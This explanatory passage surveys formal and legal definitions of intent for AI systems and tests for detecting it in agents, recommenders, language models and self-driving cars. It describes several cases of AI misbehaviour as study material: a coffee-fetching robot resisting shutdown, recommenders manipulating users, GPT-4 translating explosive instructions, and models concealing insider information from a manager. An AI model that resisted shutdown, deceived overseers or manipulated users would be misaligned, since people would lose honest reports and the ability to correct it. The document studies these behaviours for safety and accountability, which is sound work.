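Courts have had to decide what people intended for much longer than computer scientists have. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, derives a definition from English and American law, partly because a developer who relies on it has a better chance of agreeing with a court. Legal systems use different names, but the main standards are:

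| Standard | The person's state of mind about the harm |
|---|---|
| Direct intent | Acts in order to bring it about |
| Oblique intent | Aims at something else, but knows that the harm is virtually certain to result |
| Recklessness | Knows of an unreasonable risk of harm and takes it anyway |
| Negligence | May be unaware of the risk, but should have noticed it |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant |

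A person can directly intend something without wanting it for its own sake. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official because that was his means of exposing it. A person can also intend an unlikely outcome. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill if he hits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition allows for this, since it requires only that the agent thinks the outcome possible. They regard this as a weakness, because we would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win. For criminal law it is an advantage, because otherwise people could escape liability for attempting crimes that were unlikely to succeed.

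Oblique intent can be enough for murder in England. Following *R v Woollin*, judges tell juries that they may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have partly adopted, has a similar category of acting "knowingly".

Direct and oblique intent both depend on what the defendant actually believed. Recklessness also requires someone other than the defendant to judge which risks are unreasonable. Ashton suggests that this makes recklessness harder for a programmer to prevent than intent, since the system would need a ranking of harms by severity and the level of risk society accepts for each.

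### Requirements for algorithms

Ashton first lists what a system needs before it can intend anything. It must be able to observe some of the world, choose among actions, predict their results with a causal model of its own, make plans, and prefer some states of the world to others. There must also be an accepted causal model to compare with the system's own, so that a court can tell the higher levels of intent from recklessness. Ashton then sets out twelve requirements for a definition:

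1. The agent is aware of the outcome, or could be.
2. It could have acted differently.
3. It acts. Daydreaming about winning the lottery is not intending to win.
4. Its action is causally linked to the outcome. Football fans who believe they can't affect a match can't intend their team to win.
5. It foresees that its action could cause the outcome.
6. A directly intended outcome has to be foreseeable, but not likely.
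7. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it.
8. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect.
9. Intending a future result through future actions requires a commitment to take them.
10. The agent's own beliefs determine what it could foresee.
11. What matters is what the agent intended when it acted.
12. Intention does not depend on success.

Requirements 10 and 12 together cover impossible crimes. English law treats someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, as having the same intent as someone who plants a working one.

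Ashton argues that an algorithm's beliefs may be easier to establish than a person's, because investigators can inspect the algorithm's internal workings. The experiments with probes suggest that this is optimistic for neural networks, where an investigator may find information that the network does not use or miss information that it does use. Ashton also notes that some reinforcement learning systems choose actions well without explicitly predicting any outcome, so they may contain no forecast for investigators to find.

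Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition meets most of these requirements, but it sometimes fails the seventh or gives odd results for ends. In one of their examples, a student studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1, while the grades and the job each raise it by 10. The student would not need to study if the grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow, but would still study for the grades if only the job were guaranteed. The definition therefore implies that the student intends to get good grades but not to get the job. Adding a separate variable for the student's sense of accomplishment can fix this, but the modeller has to know that the variable is needed.

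Ashton's own definition of direct intent has a different problem. It requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action might cause the result, and aimed at the result. But an agent counts as aiming at a result if it had any alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this as a description of how courts infer purpose. For example, someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can't plausibly deny meaning to harm them.

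However, the rule is too broad. Doing nothing would have been less likely to kill the person on the side track, so the rule implies that the bystander who pulls the lever directly intends that death. It also implies that the mouse directly intends its footprints. If every avoidable side effect is directly intended, very few are left to count as obliquely intended. Ashton concedes that a system designed to avoid intending harm in this sense would need to balance caution against its task, since a very safe self-driving car might never leave the garage.

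### The bomb on the plane

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, illustrates oblique intent with a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, but killing them is not his purpose. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case.

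Suppose the owner of the plane values the insurance payment at 100, the passengers' deaths at −50, and his alternative, going shopping, at 1. Planting the bomb is worth 100 − 50 = 50. If the insurance company were going to pay anyway, shopping would be worth 101, so he intends to collect the money. If the plane were going to explode anyway, he would get the money without planting the bomb, and shopping would be worth 100 − 50 + 1 = 51, so he also intends the explosion. But if the passengers were going to die anyway, shopping would be worth only −49 and he would still plant the bomb for the money, so by this definition he does not intend their deaths.

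This describes his aims correctly, but it would be a poor basis for a murder trial or a safeguard for an AI system. Ashton thinks AI systems are more likely to commit what would be crimes as side effects of pursuing other goals than by aiming at them. A system told only to avoid intending harm could follow that instruction and still cause any amount of harm that didn't serve its goals.

Ashton's extension keeps the original definition for direct intent and adds a test for side effects. Choose a threshold C between 0 and 1. If an agent directly intends some outcome, it obliquely intends a separate side effect when

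P(side effect | action) > C, or
P(side effect | action and intended outcome) > C.

The second line is needed for unreliable weapons. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the probability that planting it kills the passengers is 0.015, far below any reasonable threshold. But the passengers are certain to die if the bomb explodes and the owner collects the insurance, so he obliquely intends their deaths. The test for side effects doesn't use the agent's utilities, which are often the hardest thing to establish.

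The extension also includes many harmless or justified side effects. The bomber obliquely intends to miss his shopping trip, as does a mouse to leave footprints if it knows it will leave them. The bystander who diverts the trolley obliquely intends to kill one person. A father who throws his child from a burning building to save it obliquely intends the child's serious injury if he knows the fall will cause it. The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the very result they cause, but this would not cover the bystander, who kills a different person from those he saves. Ashton accepts that some cases need a separate defence, such as necessity, because a theory of intent alone can't determine whether an act was justified.

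Software creates a further difficulty because it can repeat an action thousands of times. If an action has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming someone, the probability of at least one such harm over 5,000 independent occasions is 99.3%. Whether the system obliquely intends harm then depends on whether we apply the threshold to each action or to the policy as a whole, and Ashton's definition allows either reading.

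A fixed policy also commits a system to future actions. Ashton defines *ulterior intent* as a commitment to act in a certain way if a foreseeable situation arises, where the agent would then intend the result. A trading program that would commit fraud under a certain market condition, and could foresee that condition, could therefore have ulterior intent from the day of its release. Ashton compares this to punishing crimes before they happen, but a developer would want to know about the intention before any fraud occurred.

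### Liability without proof of intent

Courts currently look for intent in the people behind a program. In a 2020 case, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the going rate. A programmer had set that price nine months earlier in case the program had no market data. Because the programs were deterministic, the court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the code. It found no proof that he expected anyone who accepted the price to be doing so by mistake, and it refused to cancel the trades. This approach is much less helpful when a system has learned its behaviour and no programmer chose it.

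Many recent legislative proposals avoid the problem by making developers liable without proof of intent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by three members of the US House of Representatives. It would make developers liable for actions against third parties that they did not intend their models to take. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, people could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn, much as they can over a faulty car. Another Senate draft, described by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for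 stricter AI regulation, would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models while leaving existing claims for negligence in place.

Intent is still part of these debates. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for certain critical harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met other safety requirements. This test concerns the developer's state of mind, which courts already know how to investigate.

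Strict liability can compensate people harmed by an AI system, but some acts are offences only because of the intention behind them. For example, traders may cancel orders, but they may not mislead the market by placing orders they already intend to cancel. If a program learns to place and cancel orders in a pattern that moves prices, a regulator has to establish the purpose of the orders before it can say whether a person or the program broke the rule.

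## Intention as the reason for choosing a policy

A trading program follows one policy through thousands of market conditions. It may move prices on purpose in some and by accident in others, and a regulator would want to know which. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention is for single actions and doesn't separate these cases. Ward and colleagues keep its central idea of fixing an outcome in advance, but apply it to whole policies. They also propose a test observers can run without knowing what the agent wants.

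### Building the definition

Ward and colleagues first define intent for a single action and a single outcome. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would serve the agent just as well were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would do just as well to leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway. The definition covers only direct intent, and a court might still hold that Bob obliquely intended the damage to the car.

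One outcome may not be enough to explain a choice. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would have no reason to donate. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The charity also puts her on its mailing list, but guaranteeing her the newsletter as well would never change her choice, so she does not intend to receive it.

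The last refinement deals with outcomes that an agent wants but gets by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal gets lost, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines anyway. The spy wanted this but didn't intend it by sending the signal, because the signal made no difference. Ward and colleagues therefore attach intentions to *settings*, each of which specifies everything that chance decides, such as where the mines are and whether the signal gets through.

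To state the definition formally, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from the reference set. Choose a set Y of outcome variables and, for each one, a set of settings in which to fix it. Call these sets of settings W. The agent intends the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed in W),

and if the inequality fails whenever we use a smaller Y or a smaller W. "Fixed" means that each variable takes the value it would have had under π. In all other settings it responds to π̂ as usual. The requirement that nothing smaller will do is the *minimality condition*, and it keeps out side effects and lucky results.

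The probabilities and utilities are the agent's own, so Ward and colleagues call this *subjective* intention. They illustrate it with a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the man's model of the world, the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, so he did not intend the death he caused.

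### A recommender that shows addictive content

Ward and colleagues' main example is a recommender system that earns 1 if a user watches and 0 if not. Half the users like comedy and half like drama, and the system knows each user's taste. Users watch anything that matches their taste or is addictive.

| Policy | Comedy lovers | Drama lovers | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
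| Always show comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always show comedy, but drama lovers are certain to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match each user's taste | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the system always shows addictive content, and the alternative is "always show comedy". Without any guarantee about who watches, the alternative earns 0.5, which is less than 1. If we guarantee that drama lovers will watch, the alternative earns 1 and the inequality holds, so the system intends drama lovers to watch. Relative to this alternative, it does not intend comedy lovers to watch, because they would have watched the comedies too. If the alternative is instead "always show drama", the system intends comedy lovers to watch but not drama lovers.

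The result changes if the alternative is the helpful policy of matching each user's taste. That policy earns 1 with nothing fixed, so the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is the empty one. The minimality condition rules out any larger set, so the system intends nothing relative to the helpful policy. Ward and colleagues don't work through this comparison, but it follows from their definition. It makes some sense, because if both policies keep everyone watching, keeping people watching is no reason to prefer addictive content to content they like. If the system misjudged the tastes of 2% of users, the helpful policy would earn 0.98, and the system would intend to keep those 2% watching.

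The choice of reference set is as important for judging whether a recommender intends to manipulate people as it was for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's philanthropist. We could add a variable for whether a user gets hooked. The system intends to hook drama lovers relative to showing only comedy, because a hooked drama lover would watch whatever it showed, but not relative to the helpful policy. The definition requires only one suitable alternative, so the system counts as intending to hook people if the reference set contains both policies, but not if it contains only the helpful one.

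### The user who falls asleep

Some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the system a high reward whatever it shows. Suppose that a third of users like comedy, a third like drama and a third are asleep. The system gets a reward of 1 for each awake user who watches, 0 for each who doesn't, and 2 for each sleeping user. Addictive content then earns (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 on average, and comedy alone earns (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. Guaranteeing that drama lovers watch would raise comedy's average to 4/3. Also guaranteeing the outcome for sleeping users would add nothing, so the minimality condition leaves them out of the outcomes the system intends.

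Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the opposite of the right answer in this case. On their account, an agent that intends to affect a variable intends to bring about a particular value only if no other possible value is better. The best value here is a sleeping user with the app running. The system would therefore intend that outcome, which it can't influence, and would not intend awake users to watch, even though it chose addictive content for that reason.

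Ward and colleagues' repair changes only the settings in their inequality, so it still wrongly implies that the student who studies to get good grades and then a job intends to get the grades but not the job.

### The mouse

Our mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, while a mouse that always runs left has an expected utility of 0. In 40% of runs, the cheese is on the right and our mouse goes right. If we guarantee cheese in those runs, the left-running mouse gets cheese 90% of the time, and its expected utility rises to 0.8. That is more than 0.6, so our mouse intends to get the cheese in those runs. Comparing it with a mouse that always runs right gives the same result for its successful runs on the left. Our mouse therefore intends to get the cheese in the 80% of runs in which it succeeds, and never intends to miss it.

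Compared with a mouse that always finds the cheese, however, our mouse intends nothing, because the perfect policy is better even with nothing held fixed. A coin-flipping mouse also intends nothing if the reference set contains only always running left and always running right. But if the set includes always running away from the cheese, this mouse intends to get the cheese whenever it happens to succeed. The definition rests on the assumption that the agent chose its policy for its results, but includes no test of this, so a careless choice of alternatives can make a lucky result count as intended.

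### Causes, paths and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, if the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there changes nothing, so the minimality condition removes that setting. This meets Ashton's requirement that football fans who know they can't affect a match can't intend their team to win. Someone who believes that a dance brings rain can still intend rain, because the decision only has to be a cause in the agent's own model.

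They also prove a result about causal influence diagrams that lets designers rule out some intentions without knowing any probabilities. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. The mouse's decision affects its footprints, but no arrow leads from the footprints to its utility, so it can't intend them. If there is such a path, the agent will intend the outcome under some choices of probabilities and utilities, but may not under others.

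Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had already derived the same test for a related idea. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it can gain or lose utility through its influence on X. To check this, we take a policy that is optimal for the agent and recalculate X as if the agent had made some other decision d, while leaving the decision's other effects alone. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

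E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left. Its best policy is to go left, which earns a utility of 1. If we recalculate whether it gets the cheese as if it had gone right, its utility falls to −1, so it has an incentive to control whether it gets the cheese.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the path test to a recommender that maximises clicks. The posts it shows affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so it may have an incentive to change those opinions, for example because emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict. The recommender would also gain from controlling the opinions users held before they arrived, but no path leads from its decision to those opinions. Training recommenders on predicted clicks was meant to remove the path through users' later opinions, but Kenton and colleagues found a flaw in this proposal.

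An agent can have an incentive to control an outcome without intending it, even though incentives and intentions share a test. The bystander who diverts the trolley has an incentive to control whether the person on the side track dies, since his utility would rise from −1 to 0 if diverting the trolley left that person unharmed. But he doesn't intend the death. An incentive means that the outcome matters to an optimal agent, whereas an intention means that the outcome helps explain why the agent chose its policy.

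Means to an end often pass both tests. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. If someone guaranteed that it would stay on, a policy without the resistance would do just as well. The robot therefore intends to avoid being switched off, although its only goal is to fetch coffee. The example formalizes an old worry in AI safety that systems with harmless goals may adopt harmful means.

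### Testing for intent without knowing the utility

Like expected utility theory, the subjective definition needs the agent's utility function and beliefs, neither of which is easy to get from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a *behavioural* definition, which builds on Kenton and colleagues' idea that agents adapt when their actions have different effects. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and lets the system adjust. If its policy changes, and fixing anything less would not have changed it, the system intended that outcome.

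A keeper could provide cheese whichever way the mouse runs and let the mouse learn this over many runs. If the mouse stops turning towards the side where the cheese used to be, it had intended to get the cheese. To test a mouse that avoids cheese, the keeper would make sure it never gets any. The test can therefore distinguish the two mice, even though they have the same maximum entropy goal-directedness and the same diagram under the adaptation test.

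Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree, assuming that the system is optimal under every possible intervention and that it follows its policy π instead of the alternative π̂ only when π earns strictly more. Fixing outcomes at the values that π already produces doesn't change what π earns. An optimal system therefore stays with π if π̂ still earns less, and switches if π̂ now earns more. If they earn the same, the second assumption makes it switch.

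These assumptions are very strong. Our mouse is not optimal even before anyone intervenes. If it keeps running to the old spot out of habit after the keeper has guaranteed the cheese, it breaks the rule about ties, and the test would miss its intention. If it freezes because the keeper's equipment frightens it, it would seem to have intended whatever the keeper fixed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that changes its behaviour under intervention may count as having intent under the behavioural definition, and that the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

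Assuming optimality also lets the test avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour can't separate a system's goals from its way of pursuing them. If the system were anti-rational, the test would classify the outcomes it liked least as intended. Observers can use the behavioural definition without knowing the system's utility function, but only if they know that the system is good at maximising one.

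Ward and colleagues support this with Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models, but the theorem suits their purpose badly. It excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility through other variables, and by Ward and colleagues' own path test, an agent can intend intermediate outcomes only in those tasks. The later theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues suits their purpose better because it covers actions that change the environment.

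### The CoinRun agents

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

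Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting visible coins by accident. Such accidents are common. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. How often a system achieves an outcome is therefore a poor test of whether it intended that outcome.

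More varied training changes what the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to both kinds of agent. They write that the standard agent carries on to the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent with varied training stops heading for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. These conclusions are probably right, but the experiments didn't guarantee the outcome as the definition requires. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random accessible places, not specifically in front of the agent. Moving the coin also changes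 where the agent must go to get it, while a guarantee would give the agent the coin wherever it went. And because touching the coin ends the level, an agent that touches it can't show what it would do next. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to the definition. They made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or just to move right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going, so its goal was not simply to reach the wall. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave the highest value to standing just before the wall, so an investigator who looked for the goal there would have made the wrong prediction about the agent's behavior.

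They also trained an agent to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. If it had wanted keys only to open chests, it should have had no reason to collect more than it needed. This suggests that it had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

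Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to show that such agents are pursuing a goal and not simply failing. They tested policies in a small grid, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. A policy that walked to the goal's old position had a probability of more than 0.999 of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed.

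### Dialogues with GPT-4

The behavioural test is easy to try on language models because they can adapt to a guarantee as soon as they read about it. Ward and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed.

In one dialogue, a user who fears a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is on the way, GPT-4 recommends a regular aspirin, provided they aren't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help, because it changed its advice once help was certain.

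In another example, the instructions tell GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it simply agrees, but if the user suggests an apple, it keeps hinting. It therefore intends the user to say "banana" and does not intend them to say "apple". When the instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steers the conversation towards monkeys, then moves on to the fruit once the user has said "monkey". This is what it should do if getting the user to say "monkey" is only a means of getting them to say "banana".

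In the third case, a user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it does. When the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues call this reading naive and offer two others. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, much as the driver didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have understood all along, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may really have intended the user to learn the method.

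A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named an explosive. An experimenter could separate these effects by having the user say that they have no idea how to make C-4. If GPT-4 also refused then, the guarantee would not be what changed its behaviour. The ambulance dialogue needs a similar control, because an ambulance on its way also suggests that the user is taking the symptoms seriously. More generally, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The added sentence may therefore alter beliefs that the test assumes stay the same.

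Ward and colleagues present these dialogues as demonstrations and give no sample sizes or rates. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt can differ even without an intervention. A proper experiment would repeat each prompt many times and measure how often the reply changed.

### Intent to deceive

Deception is the most obvious use for a test of intent, because a false statement may be only a mistake. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) analyzes a game in which one player is either strong or, less often, weak. This player always defends, and an opponent attacks only if the player retreats. The honest policy would be to defend when strong and retreat when weak. If the opponent were certain never to attack, the player would choose the honest policy, so the player intends to prevent an attack. Ward and colleagues'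 settings make this more precise by treating the strong and weak cases separately. A strong player would prevent an attack under either policy, so only a weak player intends to prevent one by bluffing.

Researchers often study deception without defining it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, which found that 39% of them gave no formal definition of deception. The paper proposes choosing safeguards for deception research based on how much harm a deceptive mechanism could do, not on what the researcher intends.

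In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran a test similar to Ward and colleagues' on newer models. Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger. They were then asked whether the system had received non-public information. In some versions, the manager who would read the answer already knew about the tip, so a lie could not deceive her. Shkolnikov measured the probabilities that each model gave to "Yes" and "No" before it picked an answer, which avoids random replies.

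The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger for Gemma, and 13 points stronger for Qwen, when the manager didn't already know than when she did. This is better evidence of an intention to mislead than any single lie, because the models' preferences depended on whether misleading her was possible. But the effect varied widely with the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A follow-up experiment on how the prompt described the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

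Under Ward and colleagues' definition, testing whether the model wants the manager to stay ignorant requires guaranteeing her ignorance, for instance by stating that she will never read the answer. Shkolnikov instead made her ignorance impossible. Either change removes the reason to lie, but if the manager already knows the truth, the model might also tell it because it expects her to catch a lie. Guaranteeing that she would never find out would rule out that explanation.

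Shkolnikov also checked whether the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions. Telling them to maximise returns increased concealment when hiding the tip protected the profits from the trade. When hiding the tip would forfeit those profits, the same instruction should have reduced concealment, but it increased concealment by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen with positively framed questions. If the models understood the payoffs, they were not behaving like systems that maximise returns, and the theorem linking the behavioural and subjective definitions would not apply to them. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the payoffs.

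Shkolnikov argues that even a preference for misleading someone does not show that a model has a deceptive objective of its own, since the objective may have come from the prompt or the training data. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent doesn't depend on where a goal came from, so under it GPT-4 intends the user to say "banana" even though someone else gave it that goal, just as a hired killer intends a death that only the client wanted.

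## The intention quotient: scoring intent from observed behaviour

After a car hits a pedestrian, an investigator may have a record of the crash and a copy of the car's software. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would require letting the car adapt to a world in which the collision is certain whatever it does, and few self-driving systems could adapt without retraining. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score that needs no adaptation. It compares the probability that the car's policy would cause the collision with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), revises and extends the method.

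### Scope and quotient

The method treats the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process and the outcome under investigation as a set of states, such as all those in which the car has hit someone. From any state s, let P_max be the highest probability of reaching the outcome under any permitted policy, P_min the lowest, and P_π the probability under the agent's own policy. The *scope of agency* is

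σ(s) = P_max − P_min,

and the *intention quotient* is

ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The scope is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the outcome that the agent could achieve with any policy. The quotient is where the probability under its actual policy falls within that range, from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. Model-checking software calculates all three probabilities.

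When our mouse sees the cheese, the best policy gets it with probability 1 and the worst with probability 0. The scope is therefore 1 and the mouse's quotient is 0.8. A mouse that avoids the cheese as often as ours gets it scores 0.2. Cano Córdoba proves that an agent's quotient for avoiding an outcome is always 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, so this second mouse scores 0.8 for avoiding cheese. If the keeper provides cheese whatever the mouse does, the scope is 0 and there is no quotient.

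An agent that knew its world perfectly and wanted only one outcome would have a quotient of 1 wherever it could affect that outcome. According to the thesis, a real agent might intend an outcome and still score lower because its training stopped too early, it is balancing several goals, or it trained in a world slightly different from the investigator's model.

### Why some states count for little

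An incident usually unfolds over many states. The sequence of states is a *trace*, and its quotient is an average weighted by scope:

ρ(trace) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s).

Suppose a car passes through two states before a crash. Its quotient is 0.9 in the first, where the scope is 0.1, and 0.3 in the second, where the scope is 0.8. The weighted average is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.33/0.9 ≈ 0.37,

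whereas a plain average would be 0.6.

In the first state, the car could change the probability of a crash by at most ten percentage points. Its quotient is high only because its policy came within one point of the most dangerous one, and a small error in the model of the road could produce that result. In the second state, the car's policy made a crash 56 points less likely than the most dangerous policy, which is much stronger evidence about its intent. Multiplying a quotient by its scope gives P_π − P_min, so the weighted average is the total probability the agent's policy added, divided by the total it could have added.

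Cano Córdoba also defines *commitment* along a trace. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still feasible and not yet practically certain. As written, this condition is too easy to meet, because any trace that ends in a crash satisfies it from the last state, where the crash is certain and the quotient no longer has to be high. An investigator would have to specify how early the commitment must begin.

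### From a score to a finding

The investigator sets a minimum scope and two thresholds for the quotient. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues use 0.5 for the scope, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient. The procedure is then:

1. Calculate the average scope and the weighted quotient for the trace that actually happened.
2. If the scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.
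3. Otherwise, generate a batch of similar traces, include them in the averages and check the thresholds again.
4. Stop on reaching a finding or a preset limit on the number of traces.

The two-state example would go to step 3, because its average scope is only 0.45 and its quotient falls between the thresholds.

The additional traces are *counterfactual traces*, sequences of events close to the real one. An expert can propose them by asking, for example, what would have happened if the road had been dry. Software can also generate them, either by varying selected features of the situation within set ranges or by searching for traces within a certain mathematical distance of the original. In the thesis's version of the feature-varying method, the car and pedestrian move exactly as they did in the real crash, while stationary features such as a puddle or a parked truck change. The new trace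 must be physically possible and still end in the outcome.

A counterfactual trace supplies a list of situations, and the investigator calculates what the car's policy would do from each one. The trace is not a prediction of what the car would have done, because without the truck, a careful car might have braked long before the crash.

The investigator also chooses the permitted policies. Suppose a car's policy leads to a crash with probability 0.3, while the safest permitted policy does so with probability 0.1 and the most dangerous with probability 0.5. The car's quotient is then 0.5. If the investigator also permits cars that refuse to move, the lowest probability falls to 0 and the quotient rises to 0.6. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonably slow cars for this reason, but someone has to decide what is reasonable, just as someone has to choose the reference sets in other definitions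 of intention.

### The car and the pedestrian

The case study simulates a 60-metre street using a model with about 120,000 states. A car travels at up to 5 metres per second and can brake, accelerate or coast. A parked truck blocks its view of a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the road is slippery between the 20-metre and 45-metre marks. The pedestrian crosses and the car hits them. Permitted policies can stop the car only if a pedestrian is within 15 metres.

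For the original crash, the car's quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so there was no finding. The researchers then varied the position and slipperiness of the slippery stretch, the pedestrian's readiness to step in front of the car, and whether the truck was there. They added traces five at a time and averaged the results over five runs:

| Traces analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
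|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, the result was evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. The calculation took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

They also compared this car with two others, whose designs the thesis describes. The first car was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The second ignored the pedestrian's position, and the third was cautious.

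| Driver | Traces needed | Quotient | Scope | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The three drivers were hard to distinguish in the original crash, but a single counterfactual trace with a large scope was enough to separate them clearly. Scope was generally largest when little of the road was slippery, there was no truck, and the pedestrian paid no attention to the car. The finding is therefore better evidence of how the car tends to behave when it has more control than of its behaviour in the original crash.

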